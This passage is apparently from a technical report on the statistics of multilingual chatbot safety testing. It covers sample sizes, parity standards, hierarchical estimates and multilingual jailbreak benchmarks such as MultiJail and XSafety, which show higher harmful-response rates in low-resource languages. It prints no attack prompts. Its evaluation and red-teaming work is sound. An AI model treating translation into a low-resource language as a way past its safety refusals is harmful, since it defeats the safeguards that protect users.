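Using parallel prompts (the same source prompts translated into both languages) can reduce the number of prompts needed, because part of the variation between prompts cancels out. The same happens when two models are compared question by question.

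Each prompt has one of four outcomes. The chatbot fails in both languages, in neither, only in English or only in Hausa. Let b be the share of prompts that fail only in English and c the share that fail only in Hausa. A prompt that fails in both languages adds equally to both failure rates and cancels when the tester subtracts them, so the gap is simply c − b. Only the prompts with different outcomes carry information about it. The variance per pair is

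V = b + c − (c − b)²

With no true gap, V is b + c, the share of pairs that disagree. If the chatbot fails on 3% of prompts in each language, and 1% of prompts fail in both, then 2% fail only in English and 2% only in Hausa. So 4% of pairs disagree, and V is 0.04 instead of 0.0582.

| Margin | Different prompts (3% failure rates) | Parallel prompts (4% of pairs disagree) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 400 per language | 275 pairs |
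| 2 points | 900 per language | 620 pairs |
| 1 point | 3,600 per language | 2,470 pairs |

The saving of about 31% depends on how many failures the languages share. If two-thirds of the failures were shared instead of one-third, only 2% of pairs would disagree, and a 2-point margin would take about 310 pairs. If failures in Hausa were independent of failures in English, 5.8% of pairs would disagree and the saving would disappear. A tester can estimate the shared fraction from a pilot.

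Singh found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed much more when comparing compressed models with their originals. Across 1,707 such comparisons, the typical share of disagreements was 12%, and a paired test needed about a quarter as many questions as an unpaired one. However, Singh's requirement of 1,855 questions for a 2-point margin is too low. Singh calculated it with the formula above, which gives 80% power for a one-sided test, but Singh uses a two-sided equivalence test, which can fail on either side and would have only 60% power with that many questions. For the Hausa example, a two-sided test with 80% power would need about 860 pairs instead of 620.

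Pairing prompts across languages only works if the translated prompt is as harmful as the original. Kanepajs and colleagues found Latvian prompts that had become harmless in translation, and such errors can create a false gap between languages or hide a real one. Prompts that native speakers write from scratch can't be paired, though they may be the best way to find failures specific to a language such as Hausa.

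Correlation between scores on translations of the same question makes comparisons between languages more precise, but it makes the average across languages less certain. On a mathematics test with 250 questions in ten languages, Miller found that grouping the translations of each question raised the standard error of the average score from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

### The worst observed language

When a test covers many languages, evaluators often report the gap between English and the worst language. This gap is usually too large. Suppose 20 languages all have a true failure rate of exactly 3%, and each is tested with 100 separate prompts. By chance alone, the highest observed rate averages 6.5%, and it is 6% or 7% in about three-fifths of such tests. The lowest is almost always 0% or 1%. A report would therefore show a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst languages when there is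 none. The ratio of the worst rate to the best would often be infinite, because in about 62% of tests at least one language has no failures.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a general formula for this effect. When several options are equally good but their scores are noisy, the highest score overshoots the true value by the standard deviation of the noise times a factor that grows with the number of scores, about 1.9 for 20 scores and 2.5 for 100. With 100 languages, the worst language would typically show about 8%. Larger samples reduce the noise. With 1,000 prompts in each of 20 languages, the worst would show about 4%.

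Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in every common measure of inequality between groups that they examined, including the largest difference and the largest ratio. They simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups, and the measures overstated the true inequality more as the groups became smaller and more numerous. A developer could therefore conclude that a model treats languages less equally than age groups just because there are more languages. Lum, Zhang and Bower propose using the variance between groups and subtracting the part that sampling error alone would produce. In the example of 20 languages at 3%, this correction reduces the estimate to about zero on average.

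Retesting the worst language with new prompts also gives a fair estimate of its failure rate, but a good result doesn't overturn an earlier failure on a planned pass-or-fail test.

To claim parity across all 20 languages, the tester can run a non-inferiority test in each language and make the claim only if every test passes. This doesn't need the worst observed gap or a correction for multiple tests, but it again reduces power. If the languages behaved independently, an 80% chance of passing in all 20 would take about 1,550 pairs per language, instead of the 620 needed for an 80% chance in one language.

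### Is parity the right standard?

The main argument for parity is equal protection. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) draws on earlier experiments to argue that a user who asks in their own language can receive less protection than one who asks in English. A developer who considers a failure rate good enough for English speakers will find it hard to justify a much higher one for Hausa speakers. Parity also means the developer doesn't have to decide how many harmful responses are acceptable in absolute terms, although choosing the margin is a value judgement too.

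A comparison can also cancel measurement errors. Kaplan argues that an automated judge's blind spots matter less when it grades the same model before and after a change, because they affect both results. Comparing languages cancels less of this error, since a judge that works better in English than in Hausa will have different blind spots in each.

The most serious objection is that parity does not measure absolute risk. If a chatbot fails on 10% of English requests, a 2-point margin allows it to fail on almost 12% of Hausa requests. Some models fail most often in English, so they can pass easily in other languages while remaining unsafe in them. Grading a model's answers against those of a reference system has the same weakness. A high failure rate helps an attacker whether or not other languages share it.

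A developer can also achieve parity by making English worse. Suppose one version of a model fails on 1% of English requests and 4% of Hausa requests, and another fails on 5% of both. Only the second meets a 2-point margin, yet it is less safe in both languages. Philosophers call this levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) compare it to the decision of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them. They show that standard fairness methods can produce the same result unintentionally, because if only the gap is measured, harming the better-off group counts as much as helping the worse-off one.

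Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified as a temporary way to force change. For example, a county in Oregon suspended all marriage licences while the state decided whether same-sex couples could marry. A chatbot developer might similarly delay the English release until the Hausa version passes its tests. English speakers would wait longer for access but would not be less safe.

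Another objection is that equal performance is unrealistic when languages have such unequal amounts of data. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) instead calls a model fair if each language reaches the level that its available resources realistically allow. This may be a good way to judge a developer's effort, but it is a poor safety standard. Hausa speakers would get a weaker guarantee because their language has less text. That conflicts with what Himmelreich and colleagues call minimal justice, the principle that the standard should not be lower for disadvantaged groups.

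Himmelreich and colleagues and Mittelstadt and colleagues both prefer a minimum standard that every group must meet. For languages, this means the failure rate in each one must be below a tolerance. A developer can also require parity, so that the highest failure rate allowed in Hausa is the tolerance or the English rate plus the margin, whichever is lower. With a 5% tolerance and a 2-point margin, a model that fails on 1% of English requests may fail on up to 3% of Hausa requests, and no model may fail on more than 5%. The margin only matters if it is smaller than the tolerance. With a 1% tolerance, a 2-point margin has no effect, because two rates below 1% can't be 2 points apart.

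The combined rule need not require many more prompts than parity alone. If the chatbot fails on 3% of prompts in both languages, the 620 parallel prompts that give an 80% chance of confirming a 2-point margin also give roughly an 80% chance of showing that the failure rate in Hausa is below 5%. The chance of passing both tests is somewhat lower.

A tolerance limits levelling down but does not prevent it. If English fails on 1% of requests and Hausa on 4.5%, the developer could still pass by letting the English rate rise to 3%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests preventing this by adding a baseline for each group to the equality requirement. In practice, a developer could compare the Hausa failure rate with the English rate from the previous release, so that making English worse would no longer help Hausa pass.

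## Pooled and hierarchical estimates, tested where the true rates are known

Testing each language separately takes hundreds of prompts per language, and a parity test usually takes more. A developer with 50 prompts in Hausa can do neither. The simplest alternative is a pooled estimate, but it can hide a high failure rate in one language.

Suppose a chatbot fails on 20 of 10,000 English prompts and 5 of 50 Hausa prompts. The pooled failure rate is 0.25%, with an upper confidence bound of about 0.35%, well within a 1% tolerance. But the observed Hausa rate is 10%, and even with only 50 prompts, its 95% lower bound is 4%.

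The pooled rate describes a mixture of prompts that is 99.5% English because English had more test prompts. The developer can also lower it by testing more English prompts, without making the chatbot safer. With 1,000 English prompts and the same failure rates, the pooled rate would be 0.67%. Testing another 9,000 English prompts would lower it to 0.25%.

### Choosing the weights

A developer who wants a single figure for all languages can choose how much each language counts. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that the weights determine what an average describes. In their example of models trained on data from several hospitals, weighting by number of records describes the average patient, while weighting every hospital equally describes the average hospital. A developer can also give most of the weight to the hospital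 that will use the model.

The same choice for English and Hausa gives very different results:

| Weights | What the average describes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| By prompts | The average prompt in the test | 0.25% |
| By speakers, with ten English speakers for each Hausa speaker | The average speaker, if all use the chatbot equally | 1.1% |
| Equal for each language | The average language | 5.1% |

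With a 1% tolerance, the chatbot looks safe under one set of weights and unsafe under the other two, so the developer should choose the weights before seeing the results. The number of people who speak a language is only a rough guide to how much they use the chatbot in that language. Many Hausa speakers, for example, may write to it in English or not use it at all.

Giving a small language more weight also makes the average less precise. The Hausa rate has a standard error of about 4.2 percentage points, so the standard error of the equally weighted average is about 2.1 points, no matter how many English prompts the tester adds. Bi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst site alongside the average, though the worst observed rate is usually too high when there are few prompts.

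### Translated prompts are not independent

Pooling also makes a test look larger than it is when the prompts are translations of one another. If a tester translates 315 prompts into ten languages and grades the 3,150 responses, those responses carry less information than responses to 3,150 separate prompts would, because the same requests tend to fail in several languages.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, a formula from Leslie Kish that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to AI evaluation:

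design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of results per source prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten languages and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 3,150 responses therefore provide as much information about the average failure rate as about 570 independent prompts would (3,150 / 5.5). If the chatbot never failed, the upper bound on that rate would be about 0.5% instead of 0.1%.

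Adding languages soon adds little information. At the same correlation, translating the set into 100 languages gives 31,500 responses, which carry about as much information as 620 independent prompts. The limit is 630 however many languages are added, and only new source prompts can raise it.

The tester has to estimate the correlation from the results. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which do this automatically, and describes them as a "sliding scale" between fully correlated and fully independent results. Miller's figures for a mathematics test in ten languages imply a correlation of about 0.28. At that level, the 3,150 responses would give about as much information as 890 independent prompts. The correlation for harmful requests could be higher or lower.

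Ignoring such groups can change a study's conclusions as well as its error bars. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) reanalysed tests of five commercial speech recognisers on 4,282 audio clips from 105 speakers. When they treated every clip as independent, they found strong evidence that the effects of race and gender interact, meaning they don't simply add up. When they averaged each speaker's clips first, the evidence for an interaction disappeared, although the separate effects of race and gender remained.

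Whether languages also count as groups depends on the claim. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the need for clustering depends on how the researchers drew the sample, not just on whether results are correlated. The source prompts are the sample if the claim covers only the ten tested languages, but if it extends to other languages, the tested languages are also a sample, with only ten members.

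### How a hierarchical model shares information

A hierarchical model is a compromise between pooling, which treats all languages as identical, and separate testing, which treats them as unrelated. The data determine how far each language's estimate moves towards the others. The standard version is the Fay-Herriot model, which Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places from US census data. According to *A second-order efficient empirical Bayes confidence interval* (2014), they showed that it performed better than both direct estimates, which used only each place's own data, and estimates from a regression alone.

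For failure rates, the model works as follows.

1. The tester computes the observed failure rate in each language and its sampling variance d (the standard error squared). A language with few prompts has a large d.
2. The model assumes that the true rates vary around a group mean. The between-language variance σ² measures how widely they vary, apart from sampling noise. A fuller version replaces the group mean with a prediction from known features of the language, such as how much text it has online.
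3. The estimate for each language is a weighted average, γ × observed rate + (1 − γ) × group mean, where γ = σ²/(σ² + d).

If a language has thousands of prompts, d is small and γ is close to 1, so the estimate stays near the observed rate. If it has very few, γ is close to 0 and the estimate moves close to the group mean. Statisticians call this movement toward the mean "shrinkage".

Suppose the group mean is 3% and the between-language variance is 4, in squared percentage points, so that true rates typically lie within about 2 points of the mean. The chatbot fails on 12% of about 110 Hausa prompts, which gives a sampling variance of 9.5. Then γ is 4 / (4 + 9.5), or about 0.30, and the estimate for Hausa is

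0.30 × 12 + 0.70 × 3 ≈ 5.7%

The model's variance for this estimate is γ × d, or about 2.8. That is less than a third of 9.5, so under the model's assumptions the data from the other languages add as much precision as more than 200 extra Hausa prompts would. The standard error is about 1.7 points, and the 95% upper bound is 5.7 + 1.645 × 1.68, or about 8.4%.

If the true Hausa rate is 12%, this bound is too low. The same kind of bound from the Hausa data alone would be about 17%. The model attributes most of the gap between 12% and 3% to sampling error because it assumes a true rate of 12% is almost impossible.

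The Fay-Herriot model needs only a rate and a sampling variance for each language, so it could suit safety testing, where developers may be willing to share summary results but not the harmful prompts.

However, it handles rare failures badly. If the chatbot never fails on 50 Hausa prompts, the usual formula gives a sampling variance of zero, so γ is 1 and the model's estimate is exactly 0%, as if the prompts had measured the failure rate perfectly. One solution is to estimate a common variance from all groups, as Herlihy and colleagues do. Another is to model the number of failures directly. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) does this for benchmark scores with a beta-binomial model, in which each true rate comes from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0% and 100%.

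With the same mean and spread as in the example, the beta-binomial model in effect adds about 72 prompts to each language, of which about two failed. For a language with no failures in 50 prompts, the estimate becomes 1.8% and the upper bound falls from 5.8% to about 4.1%. The new bound is still too high to show that the language meets a 1% tolerance when the average failure rate across languages is 3%.

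### Why a few languages are not enough

The example assumed that the tester knows the between-language variance. In practice the tester has to estimate it, usually by subtracting the variance due to sampling from the variance of the observed rates. If the result is negative, the tester sets the estimate to zero.

This estimate is very poor when there are few languages. The table shows how it would perform if the true between-language variance were 4 and every language had a sampling variance of 9.5.

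| Languages tested | Chance that the estimate is zero | Range of 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0 to 28 |
| 10 | 29% | 0 to 19 |
| 20 | 18% | 0 to 14 |
| 50 | 6% | 0 to 10 |

An estimate of zero is dangerous because it makes γ zero too. The model then gives every language the same failure rate, replacing Hausa's 12% with the average, as pooling would. With ten languages, this would happen in almost three out of ten tests, even though the true rates differ.

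More prompts per language help because they reduce the noise that the tester has to subtract. But the government institutes' joint safety test covered ten languages, so even perfect knowledge of the rate in each would give the tester only ten observations of how rates vary across languages. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that standard methods for grouped data need about 50 groups, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, tests with a nominal 5% error rate are wrong 8% to 12% of the time.

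A fully Bayesian model averages over plausible values of the between-language variance instead of relying on one estimate, so it avoids the worst consequences of an estimate of zero. With ten languages, though, the result depends heavily on the prior for the variance, so a careful developer would report results under several priors.

### Tests against known rates

To test these methods, researchers need data with known true rates. They take a large labelled dataset, treat it as the whole population, draw a small sample, and compare the sample's estimates with the full dataset's rates. By repeating this many times, they can also measure coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value.

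Herlihy and colleagues trained a simple model on US hospital records of patients with diabetes to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and treated the remaining 73,988 admissions as the population. They drew samples of 5,000 and estimated six measures of performance, including the false-negative rate, for 32 groups defined by race, age and gender. Eight groups had fewer than ten admissions in the sample, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

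Their method, structured regression, predicts each group's result from its race, age, gender and clinical features, plus an extra term for each individual group. A penalty keeps the effects of these terms small unless the data support larger ones. The regression returns each group's own observed rate if there is no penalty, and the same rate for every group if the penalty is very large.

Over 20 samples, structured regression and two simpler shrinkage methods were much more accurate than the direct estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. One of the simpler methods was essentially a Fay-Herriot model without group features. The 95% intervals from structured regression had close to 95% coverage and were up to 20% narrower than the direct ones. A competing Bayesian method had even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often. Herlihy and colleagues did not test interval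 coverage for the two simpler methods because they knew of no standard way to compute the intervals.

Even with information borrowed across groups, the intervals for false-negative rates remained wide and overlapped for most groups. Herlihy and colleagues concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the rates differed, and warned against reading the result as evidence of equal performance.

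Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) developed a related method, *SureMap*, that adds up separate effects for each attribute and each combination of attributes. It sets the amount of shrinkage with a formula that estimates the method's own error, so it needs no held-out labels. They tested it on about 100,000 diabetes records, on income predictions by the language model Llama 3, and on recordings transcribed by the speech recogniser Whisper. They treated each group's average over all available data as its true value and left out groups with fewer than 40 cases.

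SureMap was clearly more accurate than every other method tested on the diabetes and income data, with the largest gains for small groups. On the speech data, it did about as well as an older shrinkage method. Plain pooling was the most accurate method there when samples were tiny, but other methods soon became more accurate as samples grew, and pooling did poorly on small groups at every sample size.

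The gains were larger when SureMap also used results from other organisations testing the same model. In a test with census data from 50 US states and territories, it typically halved the error of the direct estimates and improved on them in all but two places. Data from even one other organisation helped. A chatbot developer could try something similar with results for an earlier version or from another tester, if those results cover the same languages.

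Khodak and colleagues also warn that shrinkage biases results towards "less disparity" and can make a system look fairer than it is. They therefore consider confidence intervals extremely important, but their main results report only the size of the errors, not how often any intervals contain the true value.

### Adding an automated judge

A tester can often get an automated judge to grade every response but can afford human labels for only a few. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average grade over all responses and corrects it by the average difference between the human and judge grades on the responses that have both.

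Suppose the judge marks 2% of 2,000 Swahili responses as unsafe. Humans grade a random 200 of them and mark 3% as unsafe, while the judge marked 1.5%. The judge was 1.5 points too low on these 200, so the estimate for all 2,000 is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5%. The correction removes the judge's average error even if the judge is bad at Swahili. A bad judge can still make the estimate noisier than the human labels alone, so a refined version sets the judge's weight from the data.

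*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, by Kawano, Li and Parker, puts these corrected estimates into a Fay-Herriot model. The paper tests the combination on two datasets with a known outcome for every case. One has 9,324 benchmark questions in 34 task types, answered by Microsoft's phi-4 model. The test used labels for 10% of the questions, about 27 per task type, and repeated the sampling 100 times. The most useful predictor, used in place of a judge, was the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly.

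| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Direct estimates | 8.2 |
| Hierarchical model with no predictor | 8.0 |
| Prediction-powered estimates (refined version) | 7.4 |
| Both combined, with the predictor also setting each task type's expected score | 6.1 |
| The same, with task types grouped by benchmark | 5.9 |
| Direct estimates with twice as many labels | 5.6 |

Sharing information between task types hardly helped by itself, and most of the gain came from the predictor. This is probably because phi-4's accuracy varied widely from one task type to another. When the between-group variance is large, γ is close to 1 and each group's estimate draws little on the other groups. Likewise, if a chatbot's failure rates vary widely between languages, a hierarchical model with no information about the languages will save few prompts. Even the best method in the table did slightly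 worse than doubling the labels.

The judge or predictor also has to be good. With two weaker predictors, the answers of a small general model and of a mathematics model, basic prediction-powered inference raised the error from 8.2 points to about 10.5, while the refined version kept it at or below 8.2. The two predicted individual answers about equally well, but the general model was far more useful for predicting the average score of a task type. A tester choosing a judge for 20 languages should therefore check how well it tracks differences between languages, as well as its accuracy on single responses.

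The other dataset, PRISM, contains 68,371 chatbot responses that users rated from 1 to 100. Kawano, Li and Parker divided them into 63 groups by chatbot and type of conversation. With labels for 10% of the responses, the combined method cut the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.5. In one sample, the intervals for the quarter of groups with the least precise direct estimates narrowed from 15 points to 7.

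Part of this gain came from information that a safety tester would not have. The model's inputs included whether the user had preferred each response to its alternatives, and users rated preferred responses 82 on average, compared with 54 for the rest. With only an automated judge to help, the best method had an error of 1.9 points.

Coverage was good on both datasets, between 93% and 96% for nominal 95% intervals. But each figure is an average over all the groups, so coverage could still be poor in one of them.

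The groups in all three studies were mostly demographic groups, task types or combinations of chatbot and conversation type, and none was a language. Khodak and colleagues used only the English part of Common Voice, a multilingual collection of recordings. The outcomes were also far more common than harmful responses from a well-trained chatbot. Kawano, Li and Parker had to leave out groups in which every sampled label was the same, because the estimated variance was zero. In a safety test with few failures, this could exclude most of the languages.

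### Biased samples

All these methods assume that the tester chose the labelled cases at random. Kawano, Li and Parker broke this assumption by drawing PRISM samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the ones they preferred. They then analysed the samples as if they were random. The estimates stayed too low as the sample grew, and coverage fell well below 95% because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

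Prediction-powered inference did not solve the problem, because its correction comes from the labelled responses and is wrong if those are unrepresentative. The judge helped little because its scores differed by only about 5 points between preferred and rejected responses, while the users' ratings differed by about 28.

Safety data often come from user complaints, automatic flags or reviewers' choices, and each can bias the measured failure rate. Suppose a chatbot fails on 3% of Hausa requests, but failures are half as likely as other responses to reach a human grader, perhaps because the flagging system works poorly in Hausa. The graders would see a failure rate of about 1.5%. With 10,000 labels, the 95% interval would run from about 1.3% to 1.7%, and the error would not be detectable from the labels. A hierarchical model would also spread the bias to other languages.

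### The unusual language

The most important objection to hierarchical models is that their 95% confidence level is an average over languages, so the method can be right far less often for a particular language. The 95% level of a direct bound applies to each language separately, whatever its true rate.

The earlier example shows how large the difference can be. With a group mean of 3%, a between-language variance of 4 and a sampling variance of 9.5, the model's upper bound performs as follows:

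| True failure rate in the language | How often the model's 95% upper bound is right |
|---|---|
| 3% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 93% |
| 7% | 48% |
| 9% | 5% |
| 12% | Less than 0.01% |

If the true rates follow the assumed distribution, these figures average 95%, because most languages are near the mean. But the bound fails for the languages that a safety test most needs to find. Under this model, the 12% language would look safer than it is in almost every sample, not just in an unlucky one.

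Burris and Hoff (2018), in *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas*, make this criticism of surveys. They note that coverage can be nearly zero for areas far from the average, and conclude that intervals around shrunken estimates are inappropriate when each area needs its own guarantee. *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (2022) notes that the intervals do worst for the groups likely to be of highest concern, such as students with low test-taking ability and counties where homes have high levels of radon, a radioactive gas. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) raises the same concern about AI evaluation.

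*Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) can partly fix the problem by widening the intervals so that their average coverage is at least 95% even if the true rates don't follow a normal distribution. But this guarantees only the average across languages. With 20 languages, a method whose intervals always contain the true rate for 19 of them and never for Hausa has an average coverage of exactly 95%.

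Whether this matters depends on the claim. A developer describing failure rates across 20 languages may reasonably accept one wrong interval, but one wrong interval is enough to make false the claim that every tested language is below the tolerance.

### Protecting the unusual language

A tester can reduce the risk by giving the model information about each language, such as its script, its family or how much training text it has. The model then pulls the estimate for Hausa towards the rate expected for similar languages instead of the overall mean. If these features predict a rate of 9% for Hausa and the variance they leave unexplained is still 4, the estimate rises from 5.7% to 9.9% and the upper bound from 8.4% to 12.6%, which is high enough to include the true rate. The features don't help when a language is unusual for a reason the tester hasn't recorded, such as a mistake in its safety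 training. They can also produce a prediction for a language with no prompts, but that takes much stronger assumptions.

Another option is to replace the normal distribution of true rates with a heavier-tailed one, which allows for occasional extreme values. The model then shrinks moderate differences almost as much as before but shrinks large ones less. With a Student's t distribution (three degrees of freedom and a scale of 2 points), the estimate for Hausa becomes about 7.7% and the upper bound about 13%. But 10 or 20 languages provide very little evidence of how common extreme rates are, so the answer depends largely on what the tester assumes.

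Testers can check how well a model works before relying on it. Kawano, Li and Parker propose a validation score that repeatedly hides some of the labels, estimates each group's result from the remaining labels, and compares the estimates with the hidden labels, correcting for noise in those labels. On PRISM, the score came within about 7% of the true error of the method it selected, while the alternatives overstated that error by a factor of 2.6 to 4. The score is a good way to choose between models, but it is an average over groups, so a model that badly misjudges one language can still get the best score. A score for Hausa alone would depend on the same few Hausa labels that made the model necessary.

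The most reliable protection is to report the direct bound for each language next to the hierarchical one. In the example, a reader would see a hierarchical estimate of 5.7% with a bound of 8.4% next to an observed rate of 12% with a bound of about 17%. A gap this large is a warning that either the sample or the model is misleading.

A confidence interval can borrow from other languages and still keep a 95% guarantee for each one. Burris and Hoff developed intervals that do this, and *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (2016) also presents such intervals. They are shorter on average than the standard ones and have exact coverage for every group, even if the assumed distribution is wrong. The other groups' data determine how the permitted error is divided between the two ends of the interval.

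A safety claim needs only an upper bound, so there is no lower bound to loosen in exchange for a tighter upper one. If each language has its own prompts, only the Hausa results can distinguish a Hausa failure rate of 1% from a lower one. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, results from other languages therefore can't improve on the direct test. No test that limits false passes to 5%, whatever the true rates elsewhere, is more likely to pass Hausa when its failure rate is below 1%. Results from other languages can reduce the 299 clean Hausa prompts needed for a 1% tolerance only if the developer assumes that Hausa resembles those languages. Parallel prompts are a partial exception, because the English results show whether the tester happened to pick easy or hard prompts.

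A hierarchical model is therefore most useful for deciding where to test next. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a system that updates such a model during an evaluation and stops testing once the estimate is precise enough, so the remaining budget can go to less certain cases. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, suggests that when an audit identifies a high-risk group of patients, a hospital can collect more data, use shrinkage as an interim adjustment, or restrict use of the predictive model until more is known.

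A rule for when to stop testing a language should not rely only on the hierarchical model's standard error. In the example, that error is 1.7 points for Hausa, compared with 3.1 from the Hausa data alone, so the tester could stop too early in a language where the model's estimate is wrong. It would be safer to send extra prompts to languages whose observed rate is far from the model's prediction. Hausa's 12% is about 2.4 standard deviations above the group mean, after allowing for sampling noise and real differences between languages. If the tester graded 1,000 more Hausa prompts and again found a 12% failure rate, γ would rise from 0.30 to 0.81 and the estimate from 5.7% to 10.3%.

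## Experiments that put the same prompts to models in many languages

Results from other languages can make up for a shortage of Hausa prompts only if failure rates differ little between languages, or differ in ways the tester can predict. Several research groups have measured these differences by giving models the same prompts translated into ten or more languages.

### The belief that safety falls as resources fall

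The common view that models are less safe in languages with less text comes largely from two studies published in October 2023. In the first, native speakers translated 315 harmful English prompts into nine other languages, three from each of three resource levels. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, called the result MultiJail and tested two OpenAI models on it. (The 315-prompt Swahili set mentioned earlier is part of MultiJail.)

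| Languages | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese (high-resource) | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Arabic, Korean, Thai (medium-resource) | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Bengali, Swahili, Javanese (low-resource) | 14.9% | 10.2% |

The average failure rates rise as resources fall, but each average covers only three languages. ChatGPT failed on 28% of the Bengali prompts, but its average for Swahili and Javanese was about 8%, which is below the medium-resource average. GPT-4's pattern depends less on Bengali, since its average without that language is still about 9%.

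In the same data, failures partly overlapped between languages. GPT-4 failed on 27% of the prompts in at least one language, and its failure rates in the nine languages other than English averaged 6%, so a prompt that failed anywhere failed in about two languages on average. The share of prompts that failed somewhere would have been at least 42% if failures in different languages were independent, and about 13%, the rate in the worst language, if they overlapped completely. The observed 27% is roughly midway between these figures, so using the same prompts in every language should make comparisons between languages more precise, but by much less than if the overlap were complete.

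*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger set, XSafety, with 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages. Most of the prompts were translated from a Chinese collection. ChatGPT failed on 1.0% of the English prompts and 37.4% of the Bengali ones, and all four models in the study did worse on average outside English.

The order of the other languages was less regular. ChatGPT failed more often in German (14.7%) and French (13.7%) than in Arabic (9.2%). Google's PaLM-2 failed most often in Japanese (29.9%), and about as often in Bengali (21.9%) as in Chinese (21.6%). Part of the difficulty is that the amount of training data in a language varies by model. There is a lot of Chinese text online, but Wang and colleagues note that Chinese made up only 0.13% of the training data for Meta's LLaMA-2.

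### What gaps of this size mean for sharing information

XSafety has enough prompts per language to estimate the between-language variance with little sampling noise. The variance determines how much a hierarchical model gains from other languages. If the average failure rate is p, the other languages are worth about p(1 − p) divided by the between-language variance, measured in prompts. In the earlier Hausa example, they were worth about 72 prompts. The results for XSafety's nine languages other than English give these values:

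| Model | Average failure rate | Standard deviation between languages | Value of the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 | 18.7% | 5.0 points | 60 prompts |
| ChatGPT | 15.9% | 9.1 points | 16 prompts |
| Vicuna (an open model) | 33.4% | 27.7 points | 3 prompts |

If a developer tested a model like ChatGPT with 50 Hausa prompts, adding all the results in other languages would help as much as writing 16 more Hausa prompts. With a model like Vicuna, those results would barely help.

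These are rough estimates, because nine languages are too few to show much about how failure rates vary across thousands, and the models date from 2023. Sharing could be worth much more for a safer model. If the average fell to 1% and the differences between languages shrank in proportion, the figure for ChatGPT would rise from 16 prompts to about 300. This assumes that the pattern stays the same as models improve, which more recent results give reason to doubt.

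### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A model can fail on a Javanese prompt for several reasons. The model may be weak in general or handle Javanese badly, the request may be hard to recognise as harmful in any language, or that prompt's translation may be faulty. A plain failure rate does not separate these causes.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate them. They put MultiJail's 315 prompts in ten languages to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most of the models at four sampling settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected ten responses to every prompt from each configuration. GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million responses.

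Their analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the model is the student and a safe response is a correct answer:

P(safe) = logistic(a × [(model + model-in-language) − (prompt + language + gap)])

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The terms are as follows.

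- **Model** is the configuration's general robustness.
- **Model-in-language** is how much safer or less safe that configuration is in the language, compared with English.
- **Prompt** is the difficulty of the request in English.
- **Language** is the extra difficulty that the language adds to every prompt, for every model.
- **Gap** is the extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language, beyond what the other terms predict.
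- The multiplier **a** is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

English is the reference language, so its three language-related terms are all zero. If a model's robustness exceeds a prompt's difficulty by 1, and a is 2.72, the average in the study, the model will fail on the prompt about 6% of the time in English. A gap of 0.46, the median size, raises this to 19%.

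The data alone can't fully separate the language term from the gaps. If every prompt is equally harder in Javanese, the cause could be one language effect or 315 separate gaps. To help separate them, Zhang and colleagues choose 40 "anchor" prompts that behave most alike across languages and hold their gaps close to zero. They also give the gaps a horseshoe prior, which assumes that most are near zero but a few may be large. The prior shrinks small gaps strongly towards zero and leaves large, well-supported ones mostly unchanged.

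They tested the choice of anchors on simulated data with known gaps. When half the prompts had gaps that varied in size and direction as in the real data, about 27% of the chosen anchors had gaps. When half the prompts were all harder outside English, 60% of the chosen anchors had gaps, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. The method is therefore least reliable when many prompts are harder in a given language, which is the case that matters most for safety.

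### Models that fail most in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest failure rate of the ten languages. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Anthropic's five. Configurations of the same model behave alike, so counting models is more informative. When Zhang and colleagues used one configuration per model, English had the highest failure rate in 6 of the 16 models. If all the languages were equally safe, this would happen in one or two models by chance.

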